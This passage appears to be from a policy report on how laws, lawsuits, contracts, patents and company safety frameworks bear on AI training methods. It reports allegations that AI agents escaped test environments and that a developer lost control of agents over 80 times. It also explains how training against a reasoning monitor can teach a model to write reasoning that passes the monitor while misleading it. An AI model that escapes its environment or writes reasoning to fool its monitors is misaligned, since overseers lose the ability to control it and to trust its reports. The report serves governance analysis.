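On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. His claims, which rely mainly on much older law, are unfair competition (unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices) and public nuisance (harm to a whole community).

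California's suit against OpenAI covers how the company develops models as well as what it told the public. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards while training and experimenting with its models, missed signs that agents had escaped their test environment, and broke its own internal policies. It also alleges that the company admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

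California wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and a court order that OpenAI change its practices, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The order could matter most for training, because a judge who accepted the state's case might allow RL on agent tasks only with specified isolation and monitoring. That restriction on a training technique would be imposed under laws that never mention AI, and OpenAI could not remove it by rewriting a policy. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

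### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, came close to regulating a technique by name. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered some smaller models distilled from a frontier model. This kept developers from using distillation to escape the rest of the law, but did not restrict distillation itself. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's SB 53. Like that law, it applies to training methods mainly through what a developer chooses to put in its own framework. It has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

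Illinois's SB 315 also follows California but adds outside audits. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year to examine its compliance with the act and its internal controls, starting in 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. An early draft of SB 53, in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's version, also required audits, starting in 2030 to give a new industry of AI auditors time to grow, but the final law left out this requirement.

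An auditor in Illinois can only compare what a developer does with what the act and the framework require. The auditor has no list of forbidden techniques, so the audits do not give the state a say over training methods. They do matter for a developer that has promised not to let graders read reasoning, because an auditor may ask to see what the graders received as input. In California, the attorney general would probably need an employee to come forward first. The prospect of an audit gives a cautious developer another reason to leave such promises out of its framework.

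### The federal position

The United States still had no comprehensive federal law on AI in early December 2026, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). The closest thing to a national rule for frontier developers was a voluntary accord that leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed at the White House on 29 September. They committed their companies to "robust internal controls", according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Such controls could include a review of training methods, but each company would apply its own rules.

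The federal government has put more effort into stopping state AI laws than into writing its own. Congress can override, or pre-empt, state law by passing a federal statute. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Neither that order nor later policy proposals from the White House and the Federal Trade Commission could override a state law by itself, as the advocacy group EPIC argues in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

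Political pressure has been enough to stop a state AI bill without a statute. In February 2026, the White House told Utah's senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill on frontier AI, and the bill then died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft bill that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their FRONTIER Act, introduced in July and now the leading bill in the House of Representatives, would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan, whose party takes control of both houses in January, proposed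 that stricter state laws should survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The original clause threatened laws like SB 53, which imposes duties in risk transparency and incident reporting, and Illinois's law, which covers all three areas. It might not have blocked a state ban on a training technique, which falls under none of them.

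### What China requires during training

China's rules regulate more of the training process than American rules do, although they mainly address the content that models produce for the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services in 2023. Article 7 requires providers to use data and foundation models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, obtain consent for personal information where the law requires it, and improve the accuracy, objectivity and diversity of their training data.

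Article 8 covers labelling, meaning the annotation of training data by people, such as comparing answers for RL from human feedback. Providers must write clear labelling rules, train the annotators and check samples of their work. Separate rules cover the marking of AI-generated content. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the problem and report it. The article lists further training of the model as one way to correct the problem, but a provider may choose another, such as a filter.

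China's generative AI measures exempt research and development that a company has not turned into a public service. Services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment, and their providers must file details of their algorithms with the authorities. Inspectors can also ask a provider to explain its training data, labelling rules and algorithms. In effect, a developer must satisfy officials about its model to offer such a service, which is a stronger check than anything in California's SB 53.

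A Chinese technical standard sets out what officials will look for. Under the 2024 version, Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service, a developer must sample each source of data and reject it if more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. The developer must also treat output safety as one of the main measures of quality during training. For reinforcement learning, this suggests that a grader should not reward only success at a task. The standard regulates the aim of training but lets the developer choose the algorithm. "Safety" has a broad political meaning here, since the standard's list of risks begins with content that violates "core socialist values". A national standard on the same subject followed in 2025.

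China's rules for services that imitate human personalities and form emotional bonds with users took effect in July 2026. The consultation draft of December 2025, which may differ from the final text, required providers to assess the safety of synthetic training data and barred them from training on users' conversations without separate consent. It also recommended specific training techniques to make output safer, including negative sampling, which uses examples of what a model should not produce, and adversarial training, which exposes the model to inputs designed to make it fail.

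In the six-step plan, China's rules would mainly affect the data in step 1 and perhaps whether the rival's outputs in step 2 are lawful. They place few limits on a grader that reads reasoning, a probe used as a reward or agents that design training runs, unless these make the public service produce forbidden content.

### Why laws rarely ban a technique

The common argument that a ban on a training technique would soon be out of date is only a weak reason not to have one, because a ban can be revised often. A ban on mixed RL, for example, would have become irrelevant to DeepSeek once it dropped that method for V4. Thresholds based on computing power also become outdated, and SB 53 deals with this by having a state agency recommend updates to its definitions every year. A list of banned techniques could be reviewed in the same way.

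A more serious problem is that developers could avoid a ban on one technique by using another with a similar effect. Suppose a law forbade developers to use a model's reasoning to calculate rewards in RL. A developer could have a monitor read the reasoning from many attempts, discard the attempts with suspicious passages and fine-tune the model on the rest. No reward would depend on the reasoning, but the model would still learn to write reasoning that passes the monitor. A broader law against any use of the reasoning to decide how the weights change would close this loophole, but it would also forbid developers to remove garbled or toxic reasoning from their fine-tuning data, which seems harmless and may be useful.

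Secrecy is the hardest of the three to overcome. Officials can estimate computing power from chips and electricity, but a grader that reads a model's reasoning may differ by only a few lines of code from one that does not. Developers guard such details closely. When California required developers to publish information about their training data, xAI sued and called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets from the documents they publish. Confidential inspections would avoid the conflict over publication, but inspectors would need access to training code and the skill to understand it. Without that access and skill, a ban would mostly restrict the companies that chose to follow it.

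These arguments help explain why legislators prefer to regulate scale, risk and disclosure. The drawback is that two models of equal size and ability face the same rules, even if one developer used a method that makes its model much harder to monitor.

### A treaty that would restrict research

In November 2025, the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft international agreement that would go much further than any current law. MIRI is a nonprofit that considers superintelligent AI a threat to human survival. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of California's. The coalition would also stop research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, such as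 work on better training algorithms.

The team restricts research because better methods would undermine a limit on computing power. If new techniques halved the computation needed for a given level of ability every year, then after three years a developer under the same cap could train a model that would need 8 × 10^24 operations today. Methods that spread training across many small computers would also make violations harder to detect.

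This approach answers the first two objections better than a list of banned techniques would. Because the draft defines forbidden research by its effects, it covers new methods from the start, and renaming a method would not exempt it. But an official body would have to decide which research is dangerous, often before anyone knew what it would lead to. A better RL algorithm, for example, might improve a medical model and a superintelligent one equally. Many researchers would regard this oversight as censorship, and a cautious body might also block work that makes models safer.

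The draft is more convincing on how to detect secret computation than on how to detect secret research. Inspectors could track specialised chips and check how their owners use them, but a researcher can work out a new algorithm on paper and test it on a small machine. The team proposes legal prohibitions backed by several kinds of verification, and acknowledges that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

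This treaty would block the six-step plan at step 1, because pretraining a frontier model would exceed the cap. The limits on research would matter for developers working below the cap. A small model trained by AI agents that improve their own training methods could satisfy every rule based on scale, including California's, and still be the kind of project the team wants to stop.

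## Training data law, contracts and patents

Authors, web users, rival companies and inventors all have rights that can affect a training run, and a developer can't change those rights the way it can change its own safety framework. Copyright, privacy and criminal law mostly limit what material a developer may train on, whatever method it uses. Contracts and patents come closer to restricting the method.

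### Books in American courts

Pretraining involves copying, and American copyright law reserves copying to the rights holder unless it counts as "fair use". Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the copier took, and the effect on the market for the work. A developer's case on the first factor is stronger if the use is "transformative", meaning it serves a new purpose.

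Three authors sued Anthropic in 2024 in Bartz v. Anthropic. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), the company downloaded more than seven million pirated books in 2021 and 2022. It later bought millions of printed books, and its contractors cut out the pages and scanned them. Both collections went into a central library that Anthropic meant to keep forever, and its engineers picked subsets for training.

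Judge William Alsup held that training on the books was "exceedingly transformative" and a fair use. Scanning the purchased books was also fair use, because each digital copy replaced a paper one. But he ruled that Anthropic had no right to keep pirated copies in a permanent library.

The ruling covers only part of the training process. Alsup described how engineers cleaned the books, split them into tokens and fed them to the model, then noted that other steps in training and refining it were "not at issue". A developer that used novels as fine-tuning examples, or had a grader compare the model's stories with published ones, could cite his reasoning, but the holding wouldn't cover those uses. The plaintiffs also never alleged that Claude gave users copies of their books.

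Alsup left open what would happen to a developer that pirated a book, trained on it and deleted it straight away. He called such piracy "inherently, irredeemably infringing", as quoted by the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025), but added that he did not need to decide the case on that rule, because Anthropic had kept the files even after deciding never to train on them again. Two days later, in Kadrey v. Meta, Vince Chhabria, another judge in the same district, was more lenient. Meta had also used pirate libraries, and he judged the downloads in light of their purpose, which was training.

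Anthropic settled the claims over pirated copies for $1.5 billion. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) puts this at about $3,000 for each of 482,460 works, four times the usual minimum award of $750. The maximum for deliberate infringement is $150,000 per work, or about $72 billion for all of them. The authors gave up their claims over past copying for training, but kept their claims over what Claude produces and over anything Anthropic did from 25 August 2025 onwards, so the payment did not buy a licence for future models. Several people have appealed against the approval, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

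The case also contains rare evidence of a developer changing course for legal reasons. Anthropic's staff became "not so gung ho about" pirated books, according to an internal document that the court quotes, and in 2024 the company hired a former Google executive to obtain books another way. It started buying and scanning books months before the authors sued, but went on pretraining as before. Alsup also noted that Anthropic could have trained without books by spending more on resources such as staff writers and computing power. For a company of that size, copyright affects the price of good text more than the choice of training technique.

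### The first appeal, and the cases still open

The first federal appeals court to rule on fair use in AI training decided against the developer, ROSS Intelligence. ROSS had built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from judges' opinions. For training data, a contractor wrote about 25,000 memos, each pairing a question with several relevant opinions. As National Law Review's *Headnote to Self* explains, the contractor based the questions on headnotes, the short summaries that editors write for Westlaw, a legal database owned by Thomson Reuters. ROSS then marketed its product as an alternative to Westlaw.

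In September 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit held that this was not fair use. The use was "minimally transformative, at best", because ROSS's product did the same job as Westlaw, and ROSS could have worked from the opinions themselves, which are free. "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," the court wrote, as quoted in National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training*. On 2 December, the court refused to rehear the case, according to Moreno's *3rd Circ. Won't Rehear Ross' Westlaw AI Copyright Appeal* (2026).

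ROSS could have trained the same search engine in the same way on questions written from the opinions, so the ruling doesn't restrict the technique. But it depends on the model's purpose as well as the data. In a footnote, the court distinguished ROSS from developers of models that generate new text, whose use of a work may be more transformative. The same headnotes might therefore be lawful training data for a chatbot but not for a rival search engine.

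Judges disagree about whether a developer harms authors by not paying for a licence to train. The Third Circuit counted the loss of a growing market in such licences against ROSS. Chhabria rejected a similar argument in the Meta case as circular, because an author is entitled to a fee only if training without permission is unlawful, which is what the court has to decide. He suggested another kind of harm, "market dilution", in which a model floods the market with competing books. The authors had too little evidence of it, so Meta won. Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026) notes his warning that dilution could defeat fair use in a better-prepared case.

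The next big ruling will probably come from Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, who is hearing about a dozen combined suits against OpenAI and Microsoft, including ones by the Authors Guild and the New York Times. In September, the parties asked him to decide on fair use without a trial. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders on 6 November. The Justice Department has told the court that training a large language model is transformative. Stein's ruling would not bind other judges, but an appeal could produce the first appellate decision on generative models.

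A narrower dispute concerns how developers prepare their data. On 4 December, the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit revived two media companies' claims that OpenAI had removed copyright management information, such as authors' names and terms of use, from their articles (Weld, *2nd Circ. Reopens Publishers' Copyright Suit Against OpenAI*, 2026). Cleaning scripts often strip such text because it repeats from page to page and adds little to training. If the companies win, developers may have to change those scripts, which would slightly alter the training process but not the choice of articles.

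### Copyright in Europe

The European Union has no general fair use defence, but a 2019 directive lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, meaning automated analysis, unless the rights holder has opted out. For material on the web, the opt-out must be machine-readable. Universities and other research organisations can mine texts for scientific research regardless of any opt-out. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting opt-outs, and its recitals extend this requirement to training done outside Europe.

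In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, in a case against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. OpenAI's models could reproduce the lyrics almost word for word from simple prompts. The court concluded that the weights contained copies, and that the exception for data mining did not cover them because storing a text goes beyond analysing it. OpenAI could appeal this first-instance judgment. In the same month, England's High Court reached nearly the opposite conclusion about an image generator in Getty Images v. Stability AI. It held that the model was not an "infringing copy" under British law because its weights did not store Getty's pictures. Getty had already dropped its claim about the training itself, for lack of evidence that it took place in Britain.

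In Bartz, Alsup, sitting in San Francisco, had assumed that the trained models contained compressed copies of the books and still found the training fair, whereas the Munich court treated such copies as decisive. If other European courts follow Munich, developers will have a legal reason to use methods that reduce memorisation, such as removing duplicate texts so that the model isn't trained on the same lyrics thousands of times. Copyright would then begin to influence training technique as well as data. In 2025 a Hungarian court hearing a case against Google asked the EU's Court of Justice whether training a chatbot counts as reproduction and whether the mining exception covers it. The answer would bind courts throughout the EU.

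### Personal data

Web text contains names, opinions and details of people's lives. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis to process such data, even if anyone can read it online. Consent is one basis, but developers can't ask everyone mentioned in trillions of tokens, so most rely on "legitimate interest" instead.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy authorities, explained how this applies to AI in a December 2024 opinion. A developer has to identify a lawful and specific interest, show that it needs the personal data to pursue that interest, and show that people's rights do not outweigh it. The last step depends partly on whether people could reasonably expect the use, and on safeguards such as a chance to object before training starts. A developer that could build an equally good model without personal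 data, for example from synthetic text, would fail the test of need, so the test has some bearing on the choice of training method.

The Irish Data Protection Commission supervises the social network X in Europe. In August 2024 it went to the High Court in Dublin to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train its chatbot, Grok. X agreed to suspend its use of posts it had collected between 7 May and 1 August, and made the commitment permanent a month later. X paid no fine, and the court never ruled on whether the training was lawful, but within weeks the regulator had stopped a frontier developer from training on those posts. In April 2025 it opened a wider inquiry into Grok.

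In May 2025, a court in Cologne refused a German consumer group's request to stop Meta from training on adults' public posts on Facebook and Instagram. After a summary review, the court accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest, partly because Meta had told users about the plan and let them object. The GDPR therefore allows training on personal data under certain conditions, though authorities may judge those conditions differently. The conditions apply equally to pretraining, fine-tuning and RL.

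### Material that is a crime to possess

Copyright and privacy law both leave a developer some way to use material, by buying a licence or satisfying a legal test, but nobody can give a developer permission to train on child sexual abuse material. Knowingly possessing it is a crime under American federal law, with a narrow defence for someone who has fewer than three images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police.

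In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than 3,200 suspected images of child sexual abuse through LAION-5B, a public list of links to about five billion images that developers had used to train image generators. Outside organisations confirmed about a thousand of them. LAION withdrew the list and published a cleaned version the following year. Anyone who had downloaded the linked images may have had some of this material on their servers. Because the law applies only to those who have it "knowingly", a developer that had no idea is protected until someone warns it. This gives careless developers an incentive not to check their data.

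The offence also hinders some safety training. To train a classifier to recognise such images, engineers would normally collect examples and train on them, but here that would be a crime. Developers rely instead on lists of digital fingerprints of known images, which child protection organisations compile under special legal arrangements. Testing whether a model refuses to produce the material also carries a legal risk, because it involves asking the model for it. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorised testers carry out such tests.

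### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has sometimes ordered companies to delete models they built with data they should not have had. It has done so because a fine may not deter a company that gets to keep the model.

One of the FTC's first such orders, in 2021, concerned Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had told users it would not apply face recognition to their photos unless they turned the feature on, but it was on by default for most users. The company had also taken faces from users' photos, combined them with public data sets and trained its face recognition software on the result. Everalbum agreed to delete the photos of people who had closed their accounts, the numerical descriptions of faces it had made without consent, and every model or algorithm it had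 developed even partly with users' photos. Everalbum could still use the same technique to build new face recognition software if it obtained consent.

An order like this would cost a frontier developer far more than most fines, because it has no dependable way to remove a photo's influence from billions of weights and would have to retrain the model without the data. The words "even partly" could also cover later models distilled from the first. No regulator appears to have made such an order against a frontier developer. The European Data Protection Board says its members can order the deletion of a model in serious cases, and the New York Times asked in its complaint against OpenAI for the destruction of models trained on its articles.

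Courts and claimants seem reluctant to force developers to delete trained models. In the Bartz settlement, Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files but kept the models it had trained on them. The threat of deletion may still influence a developer when it plans a training run. If a legally doubtful source makes up 0.1% of the data, the developer loses little by leaving it out and avoids putting at risk a model that costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

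### Contracts against distillation

Leading American developers bar customers from using their models to train rival ones. OpenAI's terms of use have for years forbidden customers to "use Output to develop models that compete with OpenAI". Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to use its services "to train competing AI models" without its approval. These clauses are the closest thing in this area to a ban on a training technique, although each applies to only one company's models.

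Other developers allow distillation. DeepSeek released R1 in 2025 under a licence that expressly permits it. Meta's early Llama licences forbade using the models' outputs to improve other language models, but from Llama 3.1 onwards Meta allowed this as long as the new model's name began with "Llama". A developer that wants a strong teacher model can often find one with suitable terms, as NVIDIA did when it trained Nemotron on the answers of three Chinese models.

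In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of breaking its terms by using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Exposes Chinese AI Labs' Claude Distillation Attacks with 16M+ Exchanges*, MiniMax accounted for 13 million of these, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for just over 150,000. DeepSeek's share is under 1% of the total, but it could still be useful, since DeepSeek trained its smaller versions of R1 on only about 800,000 examples.

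The Hacker News (2026) reported that the companies had extracted Claude's abilities "illegally", and Fortune (2026) wrote of violations of "corporate law". Anthropic itself made the weaker claim that the companies had acted "illicitly", in breach of its terms of service and its ban on use in China. In the same post, it called distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method". The evidence reportedly includes matching internet addresses and payment patterns, which outsiders can't check.

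DeepSeek had already answered a similar charge from OpenAI, which said in January 2025 that it had signs of distillation by DeepSeek. In a later paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek's researchers stated that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that their pretraining data included web pages with many answers generated by those models. This denial covers only R1, so it doesn't answer Anthropic's accusation. Such disputes are hard to settle because a model can pick up a rival's traits from the open web without anyone breaking a contract.

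### What a contract can enforce

If a customer breaches the contract, a developer can close the customer's accounts immediately without going to court. It can also sue for damages, but it has to prove who was behind each account and how much the outputs were worth. An American judgment may be of little use against a defendant in China, because Chinese courts seldom enforce such judgments. Anthropic can do more by tightening its checks on new customers than by suing.

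A contract also binds only the people who agreed to it. If a customer posts a million of Claude's answers online, a rival can train on them without having agreed to Anthropic's terms. The rival could still be liable if it persuaded the customer to break those terms. Thomson Reuters made a claim of this kind against ROSS. A law firm that invested in ROSS had lent it a Westlaw subscription, in breach of the subscription's terms. The proxy services that reportedly resold access to Claude raise a similar question.

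Copyright does little to fill these gaps. OpenAI's terms give customers whatever rights it has in the outputs, and American courts have held that only works with a human author can be copyrighted. A defendant might also argue that federal copyright law overrides the contract. Alsup accepted an argument like this in 2024, when X sued Bright Data for collecting public posts. He held that X could not use its terms to create a private copyright system over posts that belonged to its users.

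Trade secret law offers a better chance. In Compulife v. Newman (2020), a federal appeals court held that a competitor who used a bot to collect millions of insurance quotes from a public website might have stolen a trade secret, even though anyone could look up a single quote. Collecting sixteen million exchanges through false accounts looks rather similar. But a court would have to accept that a model's abilities are a secret even though the developer sells access to them.

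Governments have so far done more to support the accusations than to penalise anyone for distillation. In April 2025, a US House committee on competition with China concluded that DeepSeek had very likely used unlawful distillation to build its model. Amodei's proposed crackdown would involve the government directly, possibly through sanctions or export controls, which can reach a foreign company that ignores American courts. Any such rule would need to distinguish a rival's mass extraction from the ordinary distillation that nearly every developer does with its own models.

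### Patents and trade secrets

The owner of a patent on a training method can stop everyone else from using that method in the country that granted the patent, usually for 20 years from filing. This applies even to developers who came up with the method independently and trained only on their own data.

Google holds an American patent on dropout, a training technique that Geoffrey Hinton and his students developed at the University of Toronto. At each training step, dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units, often half of them. This keeps units from depending on particular neighbours, which makes the network less likely to memorise its examples. The finished network uses every unit, with the weights scaled down to compensate. The patent, granted in 2016, covers this procedure whatever the training data. Google also has patents on the transformer, the design behind nearly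 all large language models. The transformer is a type of network rather than a training technique, but a developer who couldn't use it would have to change almost everything else.

Google does not appear to have asserted either patent against a model developer, although its competitors have built their businesses on transformers. One likely reason is that large technology companies own many patents and could countersue. Another is that courts may invalidate a patent on an algorithm. In Recentive v. Fox (2025), the Federal Circuit, which hears American patent appeals, held that applying standard machine learning to a new kind of data is not patentable. That case did not concern new training methods, so a patent on one might survive, but the owner would also have to prove that a rival used the method, even though developers train models in private. The closest known dispute is over running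 models rather than training them. In 2023 the start-up FriendliAI sued Hugging Face over a way of processing many users' requests together.

These patents have no visible effect on which training methods developers choose. That could change if an owner had less to fear from a countersuit, for example if a failing company sold its patents to a firm that builds no models.

Developers protect many of their best methods as trade secrets instead, since a patent must publicly describe the invention. Trade secret law forbids theft and breaches of confidence, but anyone who discovers the method independently is free to use it. The law therefore mostly affects people who change jobs, who may have to avoid a technique that their new colleagues can use. In August 2025, xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had taken confidential files about Grok before a planned move to OpenAI.

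### What this means for steps 1 and 2

The invented developer can carry out step 1, pretraining on web text and books, if it is careful about its sources. In the United States, it should buy or license the books, because Alsup's ruling favours training on purchased copies and the settlement shows how much pirated ones can cost. If it sells the model in Europe, it should also respect machine-readable opt-outs, give people a way to object to the use of their data, and test whether the model recites songs or books. Wherever it operates, it has to screen out illegal images. These measures cost money and remove some useful text, and a ruling against OpenAI in New York could make the books much more expensive.

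Whether a developer may carry out step 2, fine-tuning on a rival's outputs, depends on the rival. DeepSeek's licence for R1 allows developers to use it as the teacher. Using Claude or GPT would break the terms the developer accepted when it opened its account. An American company with assets and a reputation at home has more to lose from this than a company in China, since a court could award damages against it or order it to stop. It might also have to name the teacher in the public summary that the EU requires, which would give the rival evidence of the breach. The developer could ask the rival for permission, but a company that sees distillation as a threat to its lead is unlikely to sell it. It is more practical to use an open model as the teacher and accept some loss of quality if the closed one is better.

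## Company safety frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have each published a safety framework that ties the company's safeguards and decisions to the level of risk its models pose. None of the five frameworks appears to ban a training technique. Their limits on training depend mainly on what a model can do, and they restrict release more firmly than further training.

### From a threshold to a decision

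OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model counts as High if, for instance, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world systems without human help.

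Testing starts with automated evaluations. For each one, OpenAI decides in advance what score would suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. It tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, since an attacker might find a way past the refusals, and gives it the best tools available. Even then, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because people may later find better ways to draw them out.

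The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, or it can ask for slower studies, such as trials in a biology laboratory. If the model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI prepares a second report on its safeguards, and the group recommends whether to release the model or strengthen the safeguards first. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. The board can reverse that decision.

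Companies still have to use a lot of judgement when they interpret test scores. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded on 6 August that it could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity in Astra, then an unreleased model. It based this conclusion on a few days of evaluations and on experts' assessments. On 1 September, after more evaluations, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level, the first to do so.

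Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies more on argument than on fixed tests. Version 3.4, which took effect in July, has four thresholds: two for help with chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems with enough access and skill to commit serious sabotage, and one for automated research. Earlier versions listed the required controls for each level of danger. Anthropic found such lists "overly rigid" for future models and now describes the safety arguments a developer should be able to make.

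For each threshold, Anthropic sets out its own plans and, separately, its recommendations for the whole industry. It does not promise to follow those recommendations if other developers do not. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, in which it must explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and decide how to act on it.

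### What the frameworks contain about technique

OpenAI's framework mentions several training methods, but only as possible safeguards. These include training a model to refuse dangerous requests, adversarial training, and "unlearning", which removes specific knowledge from a trained model. OpenAI describes the list as illustrative, so the framework does not require any of these methods.

Anthropic's policy comes closest to limiting technique in its plan to keep records of all critical AI development and have AI systems search them for problems. Those problems include "training processes or data" that conflict with Claude's Constitution, the public document that sets out the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have. Anthropic does not list the methods that would conflict with the Constitution. The policy also recommends that developers of models that can automate research show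 that nobody has trained those models, deliberately or by accident, to have dangerous goals. This standard applies to the finished model, so a developer could meet it with any training method. Outsiders may not learn which methods Anthropic used, because it can remove details of its training from the public version of a Risk Report.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework does not appear to ban a technique either. It mentions automated monitoring of a model's chain of thought as a safeguard against models that might undermine human control. In its 2025 framework, Meta considers whether a model would make a specific catastrophe possible. xAI's framework, from the same year, sets some limits as test scores. For example, xAI aimed to deploy only models that lied less than half the time on the MASK benchmark.

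A framework can still discourage a technique indirectly, if the technique would undermine a safeguard that the company depends on. One safeguard on OpenAI's list is human review of reasoning that the model provides "faithfully and interpretably". Suppose the invented developer has argued that its model is safe to release because monitors read its reasoning. That argument would no longer hold if step 3 of the plan, RL with a grader that reads the reasoning, taught the model to write misleading reasoning. Step 4, which rewards the model according to a probe, could similarly invalidate a safety argument based on probes. But the developer could keep the technique by basing its argument on another safeguard, such as a stronger sandbox.

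OpenAI's clearest limit on a training method is in a blog post rather than its framework, so OpenAI could change it without amending the framework. The post, *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), described training frontier models "with no live internet access" as the responsible approach. Step 5 of the plan, RL on agent tasks with network access, would conflict with this if the network included the live internet.

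### Conditions on release and on further training

At the High level, OpenAI has to reduce the risk sufficiently before it deploys a model. It also needs strong security while it develops the model, mainly to prevent theft. As long as it has that security, it can keep training the model. A model that is too dangerous to release could therefore go through months of further RL and might become more dangerous.

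At the Critical level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. In all three areas, it also promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This is one of the strongest commitments about training in any company's framework. It covers every technique because it depends on the model's abilities, not on how the developer produced them.

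In this commitment, "further development" could mean work on the one model or on everything OpenAI trains. OpenAI also sets the standard for ending the halt. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the 2025 text did not specify the responses to Critical models. OpenAI had said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

OpenAI designated Astra as Critical apparently before it had released a new version of its framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was still rewriting the framework in August, and that most of it dated back to 2023. OpenAI had paused its largest training run but restarted it on 28 August, four days before the designation, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails*. It is hard for outsiders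 to tell whether OpenAI broke its promise, because it may have specified the necessary safeguards internally, and the restarted run may have been for a different model.

Other companies' frameworks apply at different stages. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework calls for a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before the external launch of a model that has reached one of the framework's thresholds. For its most advanced thresholds on AI research, it also calls for one before large-scale use inside the company. Meta's framework provides for stopping development if a model would uniquely enable a catastrophe and Meta cannot reduce the risk enough. xAI's numerical criteria mostly concern deployment.

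### When a new method calls for new tests

Anthropic used to have a numerical rule that took account of training methods. Version 2.0 of its policy, from October 2024, required comprehensive tests whenever a model's "effective compute" had grown fourfold, or when six months of improvements made after pretraining had accumulated. Effective compute is a measure that includes better methods as well as more computation. If a developer doubled its computation and adopted a technique that needed half as much computation for the same result, effective compute would grow fourfold (2 × 2), enough to require new tests.

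Anthropic's first version allowed only three months of such improvements between tests. The company lengthened the interval because such frequent testing left its teams too little time to be thorough. It also admitted that it once finished its evaluations three days late (Anthropic, 2026). Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed for a similar schedule, with tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. Its later versions dropped those numbers.

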